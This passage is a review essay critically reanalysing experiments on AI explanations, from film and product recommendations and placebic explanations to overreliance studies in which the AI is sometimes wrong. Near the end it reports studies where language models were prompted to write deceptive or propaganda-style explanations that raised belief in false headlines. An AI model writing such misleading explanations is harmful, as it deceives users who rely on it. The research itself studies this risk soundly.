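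The main finding, that contextualised explanations make people more willing to watch a film than generic ones do, looks fairly solid. The adjusted difference is about half a point. A smaller test with 140 people and a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found differences in the same direction, though some of its results were not significant. Nobody watched a film or rated one afterwards, so the experiment measures something close to R1 and has no R2. People may have been more willing to watch because they recognised a film they would enjoy, or because the names of familiar films made an unsuitable one sound attractive.

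There is some reason to worry about the second possibility. The model was given a list of the films each person had seen, but not whether the person had liked them. A viewer who hated *Gladiator* would still read that *Interstellar* offers something similar. Feng and colleagues warn that this can attribute to people preferences they do not hold, and that trust may suffer over time. The model also wrote each explanation after the film had been chosen, with instructions to highlight how the film fit the person's viewing history. The explanation is therefore a justification, and it could cite a resemblance that played no part in the choice.

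Smaller studies suggest that personal references do not always help. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Silva and colleagues (2024) in which 94 people liked both generic and personalised film explanations by ChatGPT. Personalisation made explanations seem more effective mainly when the recommendation was less relevant. This is a problem because a good explanation should often help people reject a less relevant film. In a 2023 study of fitness plans by Sun and colleagues, 341 people trusted recommendations less when they read in the explanation that the system had used their friends' activity on social media. If the system had used that data, the honest explanation was less persuasive, even though users had good reason to want it.

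### What clicks show in live services

People can say they are willing to watch a film without spending any time or money on it. Companies can observe how people actually spend both, usually by showing different versions of a page to different users and comparing how often they click.

In *Explicit Factor Models for Explainable Recommendation Based on Phrase-level Sentiment Analysis* (2014), Yongfeng Zhang and colleagues tested explanations in a commercial web browser that recommended products to people shopping online. One group saw an explanation that named a product feature the user seemed to care about and said that the product did well on it. Another group saw the standard line "People also viewed", and a control group saw no explanation.

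| Explanation | Recommendations shown | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised feature | 15,933 | 691 | 4.34% |
| "People also viewed" | 11,483 | 370 | 3.22% |
| None | 17,265 | 552 | 3.20% |

The personalised explanation raised clicks by about a third, from 32 to 43 per thousand recommendations, far more than chance would produce if the clicks were independent. The standard explanation made no difference. Twelve years later, Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern in people's stated intentions, which makes it more plausible that generic explanations add little and specific ones can persuade.

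*Explore, Exploit, and Explain* (McInerney et al., 2018) describes a music streaming system that learned from listeners' behaviour both what to recommend and which explanation each listener responded to. The system increased engagement in a test on live traffic, but because it chose music and explanations jointly, the gain does not measure the effect of explanations alone. If an explanation that oversells an album gets more plays than an accurate one, a system like this will choose the overselling explanation unless its definition of success includes what happens after the listener presses play.

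A difference in clicks between randomly assigned groups shows that something about the explanation changed behaviour under real conditions, which no questionnaire can show. People may not have read the explanation, however, since an extra line of text may simply have drawn their attention. The difference also does not show whether they were satisfied with the explanation or decided faster. A click can mean that the explanation was insufficient and the user had to open the page to learn more.

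Above all, users click before they have tried the item. Suppose a service recommends a film to two groups of 1,000 people each. With a glowing explanation, 100 people start the film and 50 enjoy it. With a more candid one, 70 start it and 60 enjoy it. The glowing explanation gets more clicks (10% against 7%), but fewer people enjoy the film and five times as many are disappointed. An explanation can also succeed when the user doesn't click. One man whom Feng and colleagues interviewed had no intention of watching the films he was offered, because he "understood the movies weren't for me". The explanations had helped him rule out films that didn't suit him, but they would count as failures in click data.

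Acceptance is better evidence when people already know what they are accepting. Tintarev and Masthoff give the example of a 2009 system by Guy and colleagues that suggested acquaintances for people to add to their social network. Few of the films, phones or songs that a service recommends are already familiar to its users.

Companies and users may also want different things from the same explanation. Gedikli and colleagues note that an explanation that oversells an item can make users feel cheated and abandon the system, but that it may also help a firm promote a new product. They advise choosing the direction of persuasion to suit the business strategy. Users would presumably prefer explanations that neither oversell nor undersell an item. Companies are also under pressure to show that explanations are worth their cost. Feng and colleagues estimate that, at the prices of a small OpenAI model,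 generating 50 short explanations a day for every Netflix membership would cost about $1.46 million a day.

Services could measure more than clicks, such as whether people finish a film, return a product or later rate it highly, but they would have to be careful about whom they compare. If only people who clicked give a rating, an explanation that puts off everyone except devoted fans will get a very high average. In the example above, the fair comparison is how many of the 1,000 people who saw each explanation enjoyed the film and how many were disappointed by it.

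## Experiments that compare informative explanations with empty ones

The film experiments compared explanations with one another or with no explanation. But an explanation both provides information and creates the impression that the system has given a reason, and either could raise satisfaction.

Researchers use placebos, as in medicine, to separate the effect of an explanation's information from the effect of being given an explanation at all. A placebic explanation looks like an explanation but adds no information, such as "We recommend this film because it is right for you". One group of users sees an informative explanation, another sees a placebic one, and a third sees none. If their average satisfaction were 4.1, 4.0 and 3.0 out of 5, the informative explanation would beat no explanation by 1.1 points, but the placebic one would beat it by 1.0 without giving any information.

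If users rate an empty explanation as highly as one that taught them something, the rating doesn't measure how informative an explanation is. But if the supposedly informative explanation taught them nothing, equal ratings would be accurate. A good experiment therefore also tests what people learned.

### From the photocopier to a diet app

The comparison between informative and empty explanations comes from social psychology. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports an experiment with 120 people who were about to use a university photocopier. An experimenter asked each person for permission to use it first. Some people heard only the request, while others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the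 other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large favour | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours, but no better than giving no reason for large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond out of habit to anything in the form of a reason, and consider its content only when agreeing takes some effort.

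The evidence that an empty reason persuades people is weak. The effect is a difference of five people, which the blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) estimates at 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14. Across small and large favours combined, 62.5% of people agreed when given the real reason and 50% when given the empty one. Folkes's partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), did not reproduce the result. People at the copier agreed less often when they heard "because I don't want to wait" than when they heard "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a plausible claim but a much weaker one than the popular lesson that any reason will do.

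Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the same design to AI in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to plan meals in a mock diet app for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The placebic version asked for her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The real version said the algorithm would use them to work out her calorie and nutrient needs. On most questions about trust, the median answer was 4 out of 5 with either kind of explanation and 3 with none. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Four of the ten people in each explanation group chose it, but nobody in the group without explanations did.

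The two groups differed in ways that the medians do not show. Six people strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm after real explanations, compared with three after placebic ones. The counts were six and two for the statement that the explanations made the algorithm more understandable. With ten people per group, both the differences and the similarities could be due to chance. The placebic text was also not quite empty, since it told users that the recommended meal would give them the best result. People may have chosen the salad because of that claim.

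People may also respond differently to empty explanations from a machine than to those from a person. *Beyond Satisfaction* cites a study by Bingjie Liu in which placebic explanations increased trust when people thought they came from a human, but not when they thought they came from a machine. Eiband and colleagues' advice to use placebic explanations as a baseline doesn't depend on whether this difference is real.

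### Choosing when to claim Social Security

Shymanski, Brue and Sen followed that advice in the main experiment of *Beyond Satisfaction*, with 189 people in three groups of 63. Participants chose when fictional people should start drawing Social Security, the public pension in the United States, at ages from 62 to 70. Starting later meant higher monthly payments for fewer years, so the best age depended on how long the person would live, which the scenarios stated. For couples, it also depended on how their two pensions interacted.

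Participants, few of whom knew much about the subject, first practised on ten scenarios. After each answer, everyone saw the best ages to file, which came from an online calculator. Two groups also received a message that was attributed to an "AI agent" but written by the researchers. For a single person with a long life ahead, the placebic message was that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run", which only restates the answer. The informative message gave the reason: "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later". For a couple with short lifespans, the placebic message listed the relevant factors without explaining how they affect the decision, while the informative one recommended filing early so that the couple would collect payments for more years.

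Participants then faced ten new scenarios without messages, and earned a bonus for accurate answers.

| Average error in years | No explanation | Placebic | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Test | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

People who had read informative explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than those who had read placebic ones (p = .0025). In a survey afterwards, the two groups gave statistically equivalent scores for satisfaction with the agent, measured as their average agreement with three statements on a 7-point scale. Shymanski and his co-authors conclude that satisfaction surveys alone do not show whether explanations help people understand.

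### How equal the ratings were

A non-significant difference does not show that two averages are the same, because a small or noisy study misses many real differences. An equivalence test asks directly whether a difference is too small to matter. Researchers choose a margin, here half a point, and run two one-sided tests. One checks that the true difference is not below −0.5, and the other that it is not above +0.5. They may call the averages equivalent only if both tests succeed. The harder of the two uses

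t = (margin − observed difference) / standard error

where the difference counts as positive. The published statistics imply a difference of about 0.053 points, in favour of the informative explanations, and a standard error of about 0.266. This gives (0.5 − 0.053) / 0.266, or about 1.68, which corresponds to the reported p-value of .048.

The satisfaction result only just passed the statistical test, and would have failed with a margin of 0.4 points (t ≈ 1.30). The data are compatible with informative explanations being almost half a point more satisfying than placebic ones, which is about a third of a standard deviation. However, their advantage in performance was about 0.6 standard deviations, so the information probably affected satisfaction less than performance.

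Two of the three satisfaction statements are about enjoyment, and there is little reason why knowing more about pensions should make people enjoy an agent more. The survey also asked whether the explanations had helped people understand the scenarios and given them useful insight. On these statements, informative explanations scored roughly 0.44 points higher than placebic ones. The difference was not significant (p = .091), but the equivalence test did not show that the scores were equivalent either. Answers about usefulness may therefore reflect some of the information that answers about enjoyment miss.

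The evidence that informative explanations taught people something is also mixed. Compared with no explanation, they did not significantly reduce errors (p = .073), although they significantly increased the bonuses people earned (p = .036). The contrast with placebic explanations is clearer, but the placebic group had the largest errors in practice as well as in the test. From practice to test, errors fell by fairly similar amounts in all three groups: 0.43 years with informative explanations, 0.36 with none and 0.31 with placebic ones. Some of the final gap may be due to chance differences between the people in each group, but it may also be due to learning during practice, since people read the messages between scenarios.

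The experiment also did not find a placebo effect on satisfaction. People who received empty explanations were not significantly more satisfied with the practice session than people who received none (p = .61). The group without explanations did not rate the agent, so the experiment did not test whether empty explanations make people more satisfied with the agent.

One rating, satisfaction with the practice session, did track performance. More satisfied people made smaller errors in the test, with a correlation of −0.39, so the rating accounts for about 15% of the variation in errors. But participants answered the survey after the test, in which they had seen their error and bonus for each answer. Doing well may have made them satisfied, and one of the survey statements was about whether they would have done worse without the practice. Surveying people between the practice and the test would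 show whether satisfaction predicts performance when they don't yet know how they did.

An earlier experiment has a similar pattern and similar weaknesses. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught online workers two chess tactics, the fork and the pin. A typical placebic explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", while the informative one for the same puzzle was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". They scored each puzzle with the formula

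score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

Someone who needs two moves and 50 seconds gets the same score, 0.1, as someone who needs four moves and 25 seconds, so the score mixes skill with speed. In the test, the average scores were 0.129 with informative explanations, 0.102 with placebic ones and 0.110 with none. Only the difference between informative and placebic explanations was significant, and the analysis appears to treat several attempts by the same person as independent.

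To keep only genuine attempts, Shymanski and colleagues also removed the 44% of test attempts in which people did not finish, took over five minutes or made more than ten mistakes. The share removed was nearly the same in each group, but failing to solve a puzzle is also a sign that an explanation did not work.

Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the chess groups, and if anything people seemed most satisfied without explanations. The screen blurred each time an explanation appeared, which may have annoyed the people who received them. The researchers took the non-significant result as support for their hypothesis that placebic and informative explanations satisfy people equally. This support is weak because each group had about 30 people and the researchers did not run an equivalence test.

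### Explanations that people see through

Users notice some bad explanations. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed 60 students a simulated classifier that sorted pictures into cats and dogs. Some students saw red boxes around ears, eyes and snouts. Others saw boxes around trees or an indistinct patch of fur, and a third group saw no boxes. Students rated the boxes around facial features as much better explanations. Those who saw the meaningless boxes underestimated how often the classifier was right, even after watching it classify 40 pictures.

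This is consistent with the Social Security result, because a box around a tree is not a placebic explanation. It indicates that the classifier relied on the tree, which anyone can see is no evidence of a cat, whereas a placebic text contains nothing for readers to object to. The students were also fairly sensible to expect such a classifier to fail on new pictures. But a real model may rely on the background, and a box that accurately showed this would get the same low ratings. The ratings measured whether the explanation matched human reasoning, which is the bias Herman warns about.

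In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues studied "bogus explanations", which sound plausible but do not reflect how the AI works. Participants judged whether a song had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest. They tended to follow their own intuition, and fewer of them followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested explanations at four levels of correctness. Their 200 participants, about two-thirds of whom had no technical background, learned to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves on a graph. A coloured band marked the part of the curve that the AI was supposedly using, and it overlapped with the part the AI actually used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Afterwards, participants rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale.

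| Overlap with the true part | Correct predictions (chance is 50%) | Agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 59% |
| 70% | 54% | 40% |
| 55% | 53% | 37% |

Fewer people felt they understood when the explanations were worse, so the ratings partly reflected quality. But at 55% overlap, people predicted little better than chance, and more than a third still said they understood how the AI worked. Higher ratings correlated with better predictions only when the explanations were fully correct, and then only modestly (0.28 to 0.43).

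### The illusion of explanatory depth

People can be satisfied with an empty explanation partly because they are poor judges of what they understand. They tend to believe they understand how things work in more detail than they do, a tendency called the illusion of explanatory depth. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found that people lowered their estimates of how well they understood everyday devices after trying to explain them. One proposed cause is that people who can name the parts of a system mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. Another is that people have difficulty telling when an explanation is complete, whereas they know whether they have an answer when asked for the capital of a country.

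Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion in users of explainable AI. They showed people loan requests with an AI's estimate of the default risk, and coloured each entry by how much it had raised or lowered the estimate. Participants rated their understanding of the AI from 1 to 7 at several stages. One group worked online and the other had a moderator.

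| Average self-rating | Online (107 people) | With a moderator (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 | – |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After predicting its output in eight cases | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The explanations raised the online group's confidence, and taking the test did not lower it. Confidence dropped when people learned how poorly they had done. On average, they had answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, when guessing would have given 1.86. Before learning their results, users who could not predict the AI would still have reported understanding it quite well.

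However, people who learn that most of their answers were wrong will probably lower their self-ratings, whatever made them confident. The online group already rated its understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanation, which means that much of its overconfidence did not come from the explanations. The drop after writing in the group with a moderator is closer to the original illusion, since nobody had told these people that they were wrong. The researchers would have needed a group that received placebic explanations to show how much confidence the content of the explanations added.

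Many newer studies also lack a comparison group that receives empty explanations. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people felt they understood charts about AI models better, and trusted them more, when a language model added a written explanation. A text of the same length with no new information might have had some of the same effect.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested explanations for energy forecasts with two language models as the readers. They included a placebic control to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of adding text. The models' confidence rose because of the presence of text rather than its content. Because the readers were language models, this result is at most a hypothesis about people. The informative explanations did not improve the models' accuracy on any of five tasks, though in at least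 one task the data were too imprecise to show that the effect was practically zero.

### In defence of satisfaction

Placebo experiments are evidence against using satisfaction to measure how informative an explanation is, but satisfaction may still be worth measuring. For one thing, people may stop using a system they dislike, and then they can't learn from its explanations. The Social Security experiment couldn't detect this benefit, because everyone practised on the same ten scenarios. If participants could stop whenever they liked, they might practise longer with a pleasant agent and learn more.

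However, a single rating after a short session may be a poor guide to continued use. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people expected to do better at a computer task when they believed an AI was supporting them, though there was no AI. This placebo effect disappeared with use, and their ratings after the task were no higher than without the supposed support. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), explanations made people more satisfied with an AI's refusals when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. In the long run, a system's usefulness may matter more than the quality of its explanations.

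Shymanski and colleagues argue that placebic explanations suit people who only want a quick check, such as a patient who wants to know that a recommended drug treats her condition without learning how it works. But the same explanation would reassure her just as much if the drug were the wrong one.

Another defence is that the value of ratings depends on who gives them. *Beyond Satisfaction* limits its conclusions to people who know neither machine learning nor the subject, and cites evidence that ratings from experts in the task are more informative. A pension adviser would notice that "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits" gives no reason. The cat and dog experiment fits this view, since everyone knows what a cat looks like. But the expertise has to be in the right subject. Participants in the diet app study knew about IT and still gave placebic explanations good marks.

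Baer and colleagues found a similar pattern among people who had all seen fully correct explanations. Those who gave higher ratings tended to predict somewhat better among the 23 people who predicted the AI's decisions well, but ratings and accuracy were essentially unrelated among the other 28. These groups are small, but if the pattern holds, ratings are least informative for the users who have understood least, and a designer cannot identify those users from the ratings alone.

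## Experiments in which the AI is sometimes wrong

Researchers can tell a helpful explanation from a merely persuasive one only if the AI in the experiment is sometimes wrong and they count separately how often people accept its right and wrong outputs. If every diagnosis in a test of a symptom checker is correct, an explanation that makes people accept more diagnoses will look like a success, and one that would make them accept every output, right or wrong, will look even better.

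### Acceptance and discrimination

The acceptance rate for right outputs is the share of them that users follow. The acceptance rate for wrong outputs, defined the same way, measures overreliance. Discrimination is the first rate minus the second. It is zero for users who accept everything and for users who decide by tossing a coin.

The invented figures below show why both rates matter.

| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Discrimination | Correct decisions if the AI is right 50% of the time | Correct decisions if the AI is right 90% of the time |
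|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 55% | 59% |
| Explanation A | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 55% | 75% |
| Explanation B | 75% | 45% | 30 points | 65% | 73% |

The last two columns come from a simple formula, in which p is the AI's accuracy:

correct decisions = p × acceptance of right outputs + (1 − p) × (1 − acceptance of wrong outputs)

It applies to yes-or-no decisions, where anyone who rejects a wrong output ends up with the right answer.

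Explanation A is more persuasive than explanation B. It raises acceptance of the AI's outputs by 20 points whether they are right or wrong, so it doesn't help people tell which are which. It doesn't improve their decisions when the AI is right half the time, but when the AI is right 90% of the time, it leads to slightly more correct decisions than explanation B. More accurate decisions are therefore weak evidence that an explanation informed anyone, unless the AI was wrong fairly often.

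### When the AI is no better than its users

In many early experiments the AI was far more accurate than the people it advised. When Lai and colleagues asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, for example, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight studies with this pattern. In all of them, explanations brought people closer to the AI's accuracy, but people would have been more accurate still if they had always followed the AI's advice.

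Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI and unaided people did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 completed each condition. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 reasoning questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or sentences that supported the recommendation.

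The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. For beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

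Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people did 5% better with highlighted words than with the confidence score alone. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes unaided, and they learned after each review whether they had been right. They may therefore have become wary of the AI early on.

Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive explanation, which highlighted evidence for both sides whenever the AI was less confident than usual. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve. This may be partly because the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews it was less confident about, so people who were generally sceptical of it on those reviews would have lost more correct answers than they gained.

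### Preferring the explanation that helps less

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation and asked people which they liked better. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, recommended an answer. In one half of the session it explained its recommendations with four photographs of similar meals, and in the other half with a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. The table covers the 65 people who saw both kinds. Its acceptance rates can be calculated from the published accuracy figures because there were only two possible answers.

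| | Similar meals | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 78% | 81% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 37% | 52% |
| Discrimination | 41 points | 29 points |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| People who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

People preferred the lists and trusted the AI more with them, but they caught far fewer of its mistakes. A designer who chose by preference would have picked the worse explanation. Each person saw only about three wrong outputs per kind of explanation, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same main results.

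The researchers suspect that checking a list of ingredients took more effort, so people skipped it and trusted the AI. With photographs, a mistake could be visible at a glance. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the photographs of "similar" meals showed plates of fries. Interviews with 11 people who thought aloud during the task only partly support this account. Many said that errors were easier to spot with photographs, yet they agreed with more of the AI's errors when shown photographs.

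Preferences also depended on the task. In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's judgments of the meals instead of making their own, much as Baer and colleagues' participants did with curves on a graph. This time 62% preferred the photographs, and people predicted equally well with either kind of explanation. An explanation that does well when people are studying the AI may therefore do badly when they are trying to get a decision right.

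### Neutral text, persuasive text and propaganda

A language model can argue for the same output mildly or forcefully, whereas highlighted words and lists of ingredients can persuade but have no tone. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) used this to vary persuasiveness in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Half of their 320 participants predicted whether secondary-school students had passed a class, and the other half whether people earned more than $108,000 a year. Everyone saw a table of facts about each person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 67–69% of the time for students and 72–76% for incomes.

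A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The rest also saw an explanation that GPT-4o wrote under one of three instructions. The first asked only for an explanation, the second for "a persuasive style", and the third for "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". Under the third instruction, the model described a 28-year-old manager as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

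Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive text would increase reliance and lower accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = .44), and people's confidence matched their accuracy about equally well in all of them. Reliance did differ, but not in the predicted order. It was significantly higher with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (p = .03), but the increase with mildly persuasive text was not significant, and reliance tapered off with propaganda. People may have found the propaganda off-putting, so the experiment provides little evidence of how they would respond to forceful writing they found convincing.

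The researchers also analysed right and wrong predictions separately. Reliance on wrong predictions had risen by as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases by more. This fits the unchanged accuracy, but equal rises could still have produced a small gain. If the AI is right 70% of the time and an explanation raises both acceptance rates by 5 points, the formula above gives a gain of 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5, or 2 points. In that case, acceptance of wrong predictions would have to rise more than twice as much as acceptance of right ones for accuracy to stay unchanged. With 80 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of 2 points.

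Fewer people outperformed the AI when the text was persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. With the prediction alone, 24 of 80 people outperformed the AI, compared with 25 with neutral explanations, 18 with mildly persuasive text and 19 with propaganda.

People took much longer to decide after reading propaganda, and their times varied a great deal. However, the measure favours explanations over no explanation, because the text appeared word by word and the clock started only when the last word was on the screen. At the average speed, a 200-word explanation took about 12 seconds to appear, and participants could study the table of facts during that time. Those who saw no explanation had to study it with the clock already running. It is therefore unclear from the published times whether explanations speed people up or slow them down overall. The times are better suited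 to comparing the three kinds of text, which were of similar length. Few people can read 200 words in 12 seconds, so some of the extra time after propaganda may have been spent finishing the text.

### Arguments on one side or both

For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted participants who could follow an explanation but not check the answer themselves. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged whether answers to eight problems by an AI, DeepSeek R1, were correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Four of the eight answers were correct.

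The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the reasoning trace, the long working text the model produces before it answers, and a third saw a summary of that trace. A fourth group read an explanation by another model, which argued that the answer was correct whether or not it was. The fifth group read reasons why the answer might be correct and why it might not be.

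| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

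False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It is easy to confuse with the acceptance rate for wrong answers, which is the share of wrong answers that people accept. Unlike that rate, false trust depends heavily on the AI's accuracy. People who judged at random would have had a false trust of 50% in this experiment, but 10% with an AI that was right 90% of the time.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade without informing, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this. People who saw traces discriminated just as well as people who saw both sides. They accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. The paper also states that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust over the baseline, but false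 trust was highest when people saw no explanation at all. (A footnote acknowledges this and attributes it to the participants' limited knowledge.)

The paper's figures for precision and recall lead to the same conclusion. Recall is the share of right answers that people accept, and precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. When half of the AI's answers are right,

acceptance of wrong answers = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

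For traces, this gives 76.0 × 42.1 / 57.9, or about 55%. The same calculation gives about 53% for the answer alone, 58% for one-sided explanations and 47% for arguments on both sides. These figures differ slightly from the rates in the table, but traces and two-sided arguments still tie, each with a discrimination of about 21 points.

They do differ in the mistakes they lead to. Arguments on both sides made people more cautious, so they accepted about 7 points fewer wrong answers than people who read traces, and about 7 points fewer right ones. That is a good exchange if a wrong answer is dangerous. It is a poor one if the AI is usually right. If people kept the same acceptance rates with an AI that was right 80% of the time, those who read traces would make the correct judgement 69% of the time, and those who read both sides 65%. (They would do better still by accepting everything.)

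None of these differences is well established. Each condition produced about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, and the results section contains no significance tests. Even if every judgement were independent, the advantage of traces over the answer alone in discrimination would be only about one and a half standard errors, and the reduction in accepted wrong answers with two-sided arguments about one, so both could easily come from chance.

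Familiarity with the problem may matter too. When people said they already knew the answer, they correctly judged whether the AI was right 80.0% of the time without an explanation and 63.6% with a trace. When they said they could not solve the problem, their accuracy was higher with a trace (58.9%) than without an explanation (46.7%). Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided arguments for people who cannot solve a problem, but that group had slightly higher accuracy and lower false trust with traces.

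### Reasons for believing something false

In the exam experiment, models explained their best answers or defended answers they had been given. A model can also write an explanation to mislead. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested the effect of such explanations on 1,192 Americans. Each person rated 20 news headlines or 20 trivia items from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), saw the AI's verdict, and could then change the rating. Half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw a reason for it written by GPT-3.

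A wrong verdict without a reason raised belief in false headlines by about 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation raised it by a further 0.32. Deceptive explanations also lowered belief in true headlines more than wrong verdicts alone did. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly better protected. Those who said they knew a lot about a headline's subject were, if anything, slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. Explanations that did not support the verdict were less effective at making people believe false headlines.

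Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler reason is that honest explanations often had less left to change. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but can move down by three after a deceptive one. The comparison between deceptive explanations and bare wrong verdicts doesn't have this problem, and it is the stronger result. (The answer key was not perfect. One trivia item in the paper counts "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and treats as deceptive the explanation that it is bright orange, which it is.)

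People in this experiment had only what the AI told them and their own knowledge to go on, whereas Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, also gave people evidence to check. Their 208 participants each assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, they saw the AI's verdict, its certainty and two evidence documents that they could click to open. They then had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. One group saw the verdict restated, a second read reasons for the verdict, and a third read reasons why the AI was more or less certain.

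| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Discrimination | Rated usefulness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict restated | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points | 4.70 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points | 5.12 |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points | 4.98 |

Discrimination was much higher than in the exam experiment and almost the same in all three groups, probably because participants could read the evidence. Almost everyone opened at least one document, and participants named the evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else on the screen. Those who read no real explanation made up for it by opening all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups. In earlier research that Warren and colleagues cite, few people clicked on links to outside sources, so putting the documents on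 the same page may have made a large difference.

Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people have access to evidence. Reliance did not differ significantly between the groups, but each person saw only four wrong verdicts, so the data would also be compatible with reasons for the verdict raising overreliance by ten points. Rejecting a right verdict also did little harm here, since the alternative was to do more research, which isn't an option for a patient who has to decide tonight whether to go to hospital.

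### Feeling persuaded and being persuaded

Several of these experiments recorded both what people said about the AI or its explanations and what they did, and perceived persuasiveness often did not match behavioural persuasion. Marusich and colleagues describe a study by Martens and colleagues in which people found explanations written as stories more convincing than charts of feature importance in 93% of cases. The stories also greatly improved people's understanding of the model, but did not make them more likely to agree with it. In the fact-checking experiment, people rated reasons for the verdict as more useful than a restated verdict, but did not follow the AI significantly more often.

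Ratings can also rise without any gain in accuracy. In the experiment with law school questions, 63% of people who saw adaptive explanations written by an expert called the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. The two groups answered equally well (p = .87).

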